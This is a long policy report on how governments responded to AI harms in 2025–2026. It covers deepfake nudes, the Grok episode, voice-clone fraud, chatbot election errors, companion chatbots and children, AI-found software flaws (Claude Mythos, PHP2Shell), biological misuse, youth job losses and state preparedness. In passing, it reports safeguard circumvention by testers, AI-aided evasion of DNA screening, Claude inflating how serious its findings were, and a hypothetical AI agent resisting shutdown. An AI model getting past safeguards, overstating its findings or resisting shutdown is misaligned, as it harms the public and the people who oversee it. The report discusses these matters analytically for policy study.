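The Take It Down Act's criminal ban on publishing non-consensual intimate images has applied since President Trump signed the Act in May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Prosecutors have used the first part. In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under it, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had harassed at least six women and sent one woman's co-workers fake pornographic videos of her. He was arrested in June 2025, so measuring to the arrest instead of the conviction would shorten the last gap in the table from 11 months to one.

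In June 2026 the government also seized two domain names used to publish hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos, many of them of politicians, journalists and actresses. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police provided the tip and French police made an arrest in Nice. This is decent enforcement for a new law, but experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) say such cases are getting harder to prosecute.

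The second part could help many more people, because most victims want the picture gone more than they want a trial. An experiment on X suggests that a legal deadline makes a big difference. For *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), researchers uploaded 50 AI-made nudes of fictional people, then reported them while posing as those people. They reported 25 as copyright violations, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the rest under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks. The copyright claims relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that Matthew Barnett used as his example of bad regulation. The test covered only 50 images on one platform, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

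The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency, enforces the 48-hour deadline and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. A day after the deadline took effect, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudify tools. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked 16 large platforms and found some way to report a fake nude on all but Apple's App Store. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain about a missed deadline. The agency doesn't appear to have taken a platform to court yet.

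Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford whom Indicator interviewed, expects the 48-hour rule to make platforms delete lawful material, including pictures that sex workers chose to publish. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves an image up but has immunity if it wrongly removes one in good faith. She also expects lenient treatment for companies close to the Trump administration, X in particular.

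### The Grok episode

American platforms had a year to prepare for the 48-hour duty, and the worst known episode happened during that year. Around the beginning of 2026, people on X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue later asked Grok for a list of nudify apps, it refused and called them "highly unethical".

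Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, reacted quickly, contacting X on 5 January and opening a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making such images, according to Ofcom (2026). The UK government credits its own public criticism, but Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok by then, so several governments probably deserve credit.

The formal proceedings have been much slower. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a separate inquiry on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its case in mid-October, nine months after opening it. Political pressure got the feature changed within about ten days, but the change did not remove the pictures that people had already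 saved.

Britain had some of the necessary law before the outcry over Grok, but was slow to bring part of it into force. Sharing a sexual deepfake became an offence there in January 2024, well before the American federal law. Parliament made creating one an offence in June 2025, but ministers brought that offence into force only on 6 February 2026, after the outcry.

The Crime and Policing Act, which followed in April, bans the supply of nudify tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that a person who ignores an Ofcom order about such images can now face criminal charges. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marks some provisions as not yet in force. In September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place protections against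 intimate deepfakes.

The European Union is further behind on criminal law. A 2024 directive requires all member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, but gives them until June 2027.

### Whether the deepfake laws have reduced the abuse

No study yet shows whether any of these laws reduced the number of victims, and most of the available counts predate the 48-hour duties. Indicator counted 4% more visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025 than six months earlier, so the new federal crime had not visibly deterred customers. That is not very surprising, because the Take It Down Act punishes publishing a picture, not making one. The 2026 survey's figure of 40 million monthly visitors is not directly comparable with Graphika's 24 million, because the two counts covered different sets of websites.

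Advertising is still a weak point. Indicator found that Meta ran at least 11,000 advertisements for nudify tools in 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but about half promoted websites or advertisers that Indicator had already reported to the company.

The app stores have improved more. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found such apps in March, but the same searches returned none in June. Bad publicity may have done more than the law to bring this about, since British online safety rules barely cover app stores. The stores' improvement also doesn't affect free software that people run on their own computers, where no platform or payment company can step in.

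Better evidence would be easy to get. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls for companies to include figures on Take It Down requests in their regular transparency reports. Researchers could also repeat the experiment on X, now that a federal deadline applies to users' removal requests.

Some legislators would rather ban the tools outright. Minnesota did, and xAI, which makes Grok, sued in July 2026 to block the law. The technology writer Mike Masnick has no sympathy for nudify apps or Grok, but he thinks xAI has a good case because the law is written far too broadly.

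### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud was illegal long before AI, so police could already charge someone who cloned a daughter's voice to ask for bail money. But it is hard to find the caller, who may well be in another country. Because fraud laws already applied, the dates in the table refer to rules specifically about AI voices. In March 2023 the FTC thought cloned-voice scams were common enough to warn the public about them.

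Official figures show that fraud is growing, but not how much of the growth comes from AI. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, up from $10 billion the year before, according to the FTC. Impostors took $2.95 billion of that. The agency sorts these reports by the type of scam and how the victim paid. A mother who wired bail money may never learn whether she heard a cloned voice or a human impersonator, and someone who clicked on a fake bank email can't tell whether a person or AI wrote it. The widely quoted figure of $40 billion a year by 2027 is a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte.

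Regulators acted faster on AI voice calls than legislators did on deepfakes, because they could extend existing laws. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. The ruling took effect immediately, without a vote in Congress, and callers have since needed people's consent to use an AI voice. This is useful against companies that place calls in bulk, but criminals already committing fraud won't ask for consent.

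The FTC's rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect two months later. It mainly helps the agency recover victims' money in court, a power the Supreme Court had narrowed in 2021. Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026) reports that under the rule the agency has removed 19 websites, all posing as the FTC itself, and collected over $80 million in about two and a half years. That sum is less than 3% of what Americans reported losing to impostors in 2024 alone, and the rule covers impersonation with or without AI. Newsroom America also reported that in September 2026 the agency was considering action against advertising systems that help such scams spread.

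Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious transfers. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used AI. It helps victims get their money back, but its effect on the crime itself is unclear. The number of these scams fell by 20% in 2024, according to the trade body UK Finance, but the rule covered only the last three months of that year, and the amount stolen rose by 12% in the first half of 2025.

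### False election information

The first American penalties over a cloned voice concerned an election. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. By August a telephone company that carried the calls had agreed to pay $1 million, and in September the FCC fined the political consultant behind them $6 million. Both cases relied on older rules about caller identification. A jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

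Chatbots can mislead voters without anyone intending it. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers. The test didn't measure whether wrong answers caused anyone to miss a deadline or stay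 at home.

### Chatbots and children

Italy's data-protection authority acted on companion chatbots earlier than most governments. In February 2023 it ordered Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or partner, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app had no real age checks and gave children sexual replies. It later fined the company €5 million. It took both actions under existing European privacy rules.

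American families went to court first. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old filed a similar suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT. We can't tell from these cases how common such harm is. Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on companion apps as early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, while others find the opposite or no effect.

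California's companion-chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If operators know a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual pictures for that child. A narrower New York law had taken effect two months earlier. Governor Newsom vetoed a much stricter California bill, which would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, because he feared it would amount to a general ban.

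China adopted rules on human-like AI services in 2026. Its internet regulator's draft, published in December 2025, went further than California's law. It proposed a reminder after two hours of use for users of any age, a human to take over when someone talked explicitly of suicide, and a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship. Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover many AI companions. Osborne Clarke explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to its user, doesn't search several websites and doesn't produce pornography. The new Crime and Policing Act doesn't close this gap itself, but it lets ministers do so.

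In a blunter response, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026 (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A ban in class may help teachers, but it does little to keep children from using companion apps on their own phones at night. New York's ban also excludes high school students, who are about the same age as the boys in the two lawsuits.

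Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures made children safer. The school bans are three months old, and the annual reports that California requires from chatbot operators don't start until July 2027. Those reports will include how often operators referred users to crisis services, but not how many children came to harm.

### Whether courts moved faster than legislatures

The courts acted first on chatbots. Garcia filed her case 15 months before California's law took effect. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of it proceed, and declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. That ruling made similar lawsuits a serious financial threat. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which is more than California's law requires. The lawsuits were not the only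 reason, since the company was also under pressure from regulators and Newsom had signed the law, which Garcia had campaigned for, two weeks earlier.

San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of nudify website operators in August 2024, nine months before the Take It Down Act became law. He told Indicator that 11 of the sites had since shut down, at least in California. But only two defendants had settled, and the city still couldn't find one of the others to serve the papers. Lawsuits work best against companies with a known address and enough money to pay, and they are nearly useless against anonymous fraudsters.

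A family that sues Character.AI now may find little left to collect. The company, once worth over $1 billion, declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot reported that attorneys general from 42 states objected to a sale of users' chats. In December the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is due to keep running, and adults' data will go to the buyer, but the company says under-18s' accounts and data will not.

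In January 2026, Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, so no jury decided whether a chatbot's maker is responsible for what the chatbot tells a child. The same week, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, relying mainly on consumer-protection law that long predates chatbots. California's law should make future families' cases simpler, because it specifies what operators must do and lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

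## How governments met cyberattacks, biological misuse and job losses

Cyberattacks, biological misuse and job losses affect whole societies, so governments can't leave them to the courts. A grieving family can sue a company over what its chatbot told their son, but a graduate who gets no interviews usually can't tell whether AI is the reason, and nobody can sue over a pandemic that hasn't happened. The evidence differs for each risk. Cyberattacks leave logs that investigators can count, and job losses show up in payroll records, mixed with the effects of everything else that influences hiring. No publicly known biological attack has depended on AI, so anyone judging the response to that risk has to rely on indirect evidence.

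### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers break in. Anthropic instead gave it to a small group of organisations that make or run important software, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). These organisations were to find and fix the flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable model.

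OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 on little more than a suspicion, but Anthropic had much stronger evidence for restricting Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Simon Willison, a software developer with no stake in the project, thought the restriction sounded "necessary" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

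Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the announcement, because describing a model as too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company XBOW suggest he was wrong, although Anthropic chose which results to quote. He was right that almost none of the flaws had been fixed.

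By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of free, open-source software, who are often volunteers, and they had fixed 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 97 fixes out of 1,596 reports when flaws of every severity were counted. It was still early, since maintainers by convention get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies with paid staff did far better. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a model already on general release to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

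The backlog remained at the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public list of disclosures almost five months after the launch. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but only about a tenth had reached the maintainers who could fix them. The list showed 202 fixes and Anthropic's dashboard showed 421, but even the higher number is less than a fifth of the flaws reported to maintainers. Claude had also exaggerated the danger. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the figures come from Anthropic's own records.

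Defenders had a short head start. On 2 June Anthropic widened access to about 200 organisations, as noted in A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. A week later it released models of the same class to the public, according to mythos.one, an unofficial website and a weak source. If that date is right, defenders had nine weeks, less than the 90 days maintainers normally get to fix a single flaw. The public version reportedly passes high-risk requests to a different model, so attackers may not have gained the full ability in June. Anthropic expected other companies to build equally capable models soon.

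Speed matters because attackers now exploit flaws soon after they become public. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that when WordPress, software that runs many websites, issued an emergency fix on 17 July, attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later. A small business that updates its website once a month cannot install fixes that quickly.

### What the American government added

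President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order creates a process for the government to review the most capable models before release, but developers don't have to take part. The order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or permit, according to *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird. Its opening section, published in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes American success partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

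In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching software flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It was aimed at the right problem, because flaws had become easy to find and the difficulty was deciding which to fix first. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help with prioritizing fixes.

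It is less clear who is in charge. The obvious agency is CISA, which defends civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run power grids, water systems and hospitals. But Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the White House had left CISA out of the new group. Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with those companies without CISA.

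### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers had to fix two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a server. This was the closest yet to a full test of how well defenders cope when AI speeds up the discovery of flaws.

In 2024, a developer noticed the first signs of the problem while fixing a finding from an outside audit of PHP, which the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency had funded. Nobody could show that an attacker could exploit it, and the small security team couldn't agree on a fix. Work stopped and started for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to a lack of resources and the team's habit of deciding by consensus.

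AI-assisted researchers ended the delay. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that the flaw was exploitable, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The Foundation made the fix its top security priority. Over the next ten weeks its staff worked on it, eventually around the clock, and secretly helped the largest web-hosting companies prepare. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped security firms get protections ready for their customers before the announcement.

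Word leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the developers published their fixes the next day. Attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the following day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any attempt succeed by then.

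Governments mostly protected their own systems. Britain had 32 services offline on 22 October, mainly as a precaution while staff installed updates, and France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance, according to Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026). Some Japanese banks and airlines also took services offline. These shutdowns were inconvenient but less harmful than a successful attack would have been.

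The expected wave of mass hacking didn't come. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the secret preparation but also luck, because the flaws proved hard to exploit. There was still some damage. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls across four countries and got into a network connected to the American government. The same day, CISA was still urging federal agencies to patch (Kelly, 2026, *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). In November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the October release had not completely fixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

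So defenders did gain time, mainly from companies and a badly underfunded nonprofit. The response passes the test of foresight, since Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would find software flaws. Its timeliness was poor for two years, then excellent for ten weeks. It probably reduced the harm, although nobody can tell how much of that was due to good preparation and how much to the flaws being awkward to exploit. Enforcement is the weakest part, because most of this work was voluntary. One exception is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which since September 2026 has required makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively using. Most of its other duties don't start until December 2027.

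Nick Leiserson, of the Institute for Security and Technology, told a congressional hearing that, more than at any time in his career, "we need Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions" (Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). The PHP Foundation's experience supports his view. Since July its security team, a few people on whom more than two-thirds of the web depended, had worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

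### Judging the response to a biological attack that hasn't happened

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against biological misuse without proof that the model was dangerous. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's safeguards include closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and filters that block dangerous answers.

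One good experiment suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't help novices much. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to attempt a set of related laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The result is reassuring about the models tested, but it is weak evidence about those of December 2026.

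The absence of a catastrophic biological attack is almost no evidence that the precautions worked, and it is equally weak evidence that they were unnecessary. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an attack is 1% a year if governments do nothing, and that a policy halves it. The probability of a decade without an attack would be about 90% without the policy and about 95% with it.

A better method is to test each part of the defence separately, as the UK AI Security Institute did with safeguards on AI models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its experts got around the safeguards in every system they tested, but this took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The added time greatly improves protection against impatient amateurs, but only modestly against determined groups.

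Researchers have also tested the companies that make DNA to order. An attacker might need such a company, so the better suppliers check both the customer and whether the order matches a known dangerous sequence. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders that a careful supplier should have stopped. In 2024 they reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled them. Microsoft researchers later found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. They told suppliers and helped improve the software before publishing in 2025, much as security researchers do with software flaws. The improved software caught most of the redesigned proteins.

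The rules on screening DNA orders are weak, although the case for screening is strong. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, just as the requirement was taking effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. Even the original rule would not have covered a private buyer with no federal grant. In early 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The European Commission had proposed a similar duty in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member governments must still approve it. Britain has published voluntary guidance for suppliers.

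This delay is hard to defend, because screening is fairly cheap and few people oppose it in principle. Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and a compulsory rule would stop less careful rivals from undercutting them. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test, which the study found models had already done. It fell to 0.4% if governments also made screening compulsory and AI models had stronger safeguards. These numbers are informed guesses, but they suggest that two ordinary measures could remove most of the added risk.

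Specialised biological tools, which predict the shapes of proteins or design genetic sequences, are another gap in safeguards. Academics often publish them for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that only 3% of 375 such tools have any safeguards. That figure alone overstates the problem, because many of the tools could hardly help anyone do harm. However, the report also states that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Adding safeguards to these tools after release is harder than adding a filter to a company's chatbot, because nobody can recall the copies that laboratories have already downloaded.

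Large developers now have some legal duties. California's SB 53 requires them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and the EU's AI Act requires similar assessments for the most powerful general-purpose models. These laws mostly don't cover a university group with a small protein model. Governments could learn from near misses which gap matters most, but they would first have to collect reports of them. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

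### What the studies of young workers found

Economists foresaw that AI would threaten jobs, but they were often wrong about which ones. In a 2013 paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation. They rated software developers among the least at risk. A decade later, young software developers were among the first workers whose job prospects worried economists.

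The best-known evidence comes from Stanford University. In *No Widespread Displacement*, published in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had put a similar gap at 13%. In that first study they used monthly records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, which cover millions of workers. They compared jobs within the same firm, so that one employer's bad year wouldn't look like an effect of AI.

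A 19% gap doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of these jobs. For example, a 10% fall in employment of young programmers and an 11% rise in employment of young care workers would produce the same gap. Studies from three other countries help show how much of the pattern holds elsewhere.

| Country | What the researchers examined | What they found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Employment of young people in exposed jobs, relative to peers | A 19% gap | Interest rates rose and technology companies cut staff in the same period |
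| France | Hiring of young people on permanent contracts since late 2022 | A larger fall in exposed occupations, but no discernible fall in total headcount | A drop in hiring may take years to affect headcount |
| Canada | Hiring of young people in jobs with high and low exposure | A fall in both, with no broad evidence that AI was the cause | A broad average can hide losses in a few occupations |
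| South Korea | Jobs held by 15- to 29-year-olds, by industry, from July 2022 to July 2025 | 211,000 fewer jobs, 208,000 of them in more exposed industries | The number of young Koreans is shrinking, and an industry contains many kinds of job |

The French results come from the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). The Canadian results are Statistics Canada's, as described in Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The Korean figures come from an October 2025 Bank of Korea study based on pension records. The study also found that people in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs over the same three years, many of them in the exposed industries.

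The French and Korean findings fit the Stanford one fairly well. An employer who thinks AI can do a junior's work can leave the next vacancy unfilled rather than dismiss anyone, and keep the experienced staff, who have knowledge that AI lacks. That would hurt young people first and barely change total employment. The Canadian study is the best reason for caution, because if hiring also fell in jobs that AI can hardly do, something else must explain part of the decline.

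All four studies rely on estimates of which jobs AI could do, and none includes direct evidence of an employer choosing AI over an applicant. AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, by an uncertain amount, without yet causing mass unemployment. Governments can help young people who can't find work without being certain of the cause, but they need some idea of whether the vacancies will return.

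### Retraining, insurance and tax

Most governments have responded to job losses with training. In January 2026 the British government and a group of companies set a goal of giving ten million workers AI skills by 2030, and the government created a unit to study the future of work. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told the Treasury to clarify that employers could pay for AI training tax-free, and told the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs. This kind of training is useful to people who already have jobs, but much less useful to a trained programmer who can't get a first one.

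Retraining people after they lose their jobs is harder and more expensive, but it can work. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. Workers who entered it earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who didn't, although the benefit faded towards the end. The programme never covered people who lost their jobs to software, and Congress let it lapse in July 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT.

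Singapore has gone further than most governments. Since 2024 it has given citizens aged 40 and over a S$4,000 credit for approved courses, and since 2025 it has offered people on longer full-time courses up to S$3,000 a month while they study. Another scheme, begun in 2025, pays people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months if they keep looking for work. These schemes cover any cause of job loss, which is sensible because officials can't reliably tell whether AI was responsible. But the training benefits favour older workers, while the early evidence of harm concerns people in their twenties.

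American unemployment insurance has a worse version of the same weakness. It generally pays only people who earned enough in a recent job, so a graduate who has never worked gets nothing.

Tax policy has mostly encouraged automation. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the American tax system taxed income from labour at over 25% but income from equipment and software at only about 5%. A 2025 law then permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately. South Korea moved slightly the other way in 2017 by reducing a tax break for investment in automation. Taxing automation more heavily could discourage useful investment, so reducing taxes on hiring young people might be a better first step.

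Governments can't target any of these measures well without better information. In March 2025 New York State began asking companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI or other automation was a cause. None of the hundreds of companies that filed in the first months ticked it. They may have been telling the truth, but companies have little reason to volunteer that they replaced people with software. The form also misses the most likely harm, which is that companies advertise fewer jobs, because it covers only layoffs.

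### Why cyber defence got the fastest response

| Risk | Responsible agency | Measurable harm | Organised constituency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, though the White House has sidelined America's | Partly, through logs of attempts and break-ins | Strong: software companies, banks and security firms |
| Biological misuse | Divided among health, research and security officials | No attacks to count, but testers can measure gaps | Small: biosecurity experts and some DNA suppliers |
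| Job losses | Labour ministries, mostly without powers specific to AI | Yes, but the share due to AI is uncertain | Unions, which mainly represent people with jobs |

People at risk from cyberattacks could protect themselves, which was a great advantage. A bank that patches its servers gets most of the benefit, so it acts without waiting for a law. By contrast, a DNA supplier that turns away a suspicious customer loses a sale, while the benefit of preventing disease goes to the public. Governments normally need to make rules in this situation, but few voters demand rules against biological misuse, and no recent disaster has pushed governments to act.

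The response to job losses shows that being able to measure a harm isn't enough to ensure protection from it either. Organised workers won protection without waiting for legislation. Hollywood's screenwriters secured limits on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, and dockworkers on America's east coast won restrictions on automated cranes in their latest contract. But unions negotiate for existing employees, and the 22-year-olds in the Stanford study are mostly still looking for work.

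## What states are equipped to do, and against which risks

Defenders coped with the PHP emergency partly because security teams, hosting companies and national cyber centres already knew how to work together. Few governments have anything comparable for frontier AI as a whole. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment tried to measure what 24 countries have in place, from the United States and China to Egypt and Ethiopia. Its researchers looked for public evidence, up to 31 August 2026, of 22 capabilities in six areas: institutions, technical testing, verification, monitoring and emergency response, accountability, and international cooperation.

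| Capability | Countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent checks on compliance | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and review afterwards | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
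| Rules on what AI agents may do and who answers for them | About a third |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Control over deployment, including power to suspend a system | About a fifth |

Governments did best at work they already know how to do, such as writing standards and publishing warnings, and worst where they would have to find out what a company's AI system is doing and stop it if necessary.

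### What the grades measure

The researchers broke the 22 capabilities down into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They graded each capability from S, the best, down to D, and counted the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements".

For incident reporting, a country gets an A if it has an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record since 2024 of officials handling a particular incident. A country with the channel and the duty but no such record gets a B. On the four tests of adequacy, the grades therefore offer some evidence about enforcement but none about whether anyone suffered less harm. The researchers scored arrangements, not results, so a country that handled one incident badly can get the same grade as one that handled fifty well.

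Some grades are also much easier to get than others. A country can earn credit on standards by adopting international ones unchanged and joining the committee that writes them. It can score well on control over deployment only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product since 2024. Indonesia's block on Grok in January 2026, over fake nudes, seems to qualify. A government could therefore do well on this measure by blocking chatbots, even if it couldn't stop an AI agent that resisted shutdown.

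Other choices probably make governments look less prepared than they are. The researchers ignored general cybersecurity and data-protection rules that don't mention AI, some of which would be useful in an AI emergency. A "no" means only that they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that publishes little scores badly. On the other hand, they chose countries partly because public information was available, and countries outside the sample may well be less prepared. They also left out military AI.

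The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed alongside British and other foreign researchers. The conference published no overall scores or rankings, which leaves less room for favouritism. The general pattern is also plausible, because testing AI systems takes specialist staff and years of investment, while a government can adopt a standard quickly.

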